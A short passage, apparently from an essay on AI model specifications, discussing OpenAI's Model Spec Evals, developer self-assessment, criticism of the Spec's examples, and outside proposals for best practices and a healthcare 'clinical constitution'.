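Developers also do much of the checking. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Spec. These tests are valuable because OpenAI can repeat them for every new model. But unlike doctors, who don't set their own licensing exams, OpenAI writes the rules, chooses the tests and decides whether a low score should delay a release.

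Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks most of the October edits are improvements. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they are little help with difficult cases. The job offer would be a better example than most, because writing a fluent acceptance letter and asking whether she has decided can both look helpful.

Outsiders are starting to propose how developers should write model specs. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on the subject and offered some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. For healthcare, *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) calls for a "clinical constitution" that developers would write with the medical professions, after consulting people who have lived with illness. A developer could give such consultation some force by adopting the voting rule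 from IPDAS 5.0, which would let users block changes to the rules for handling half-formed requests.
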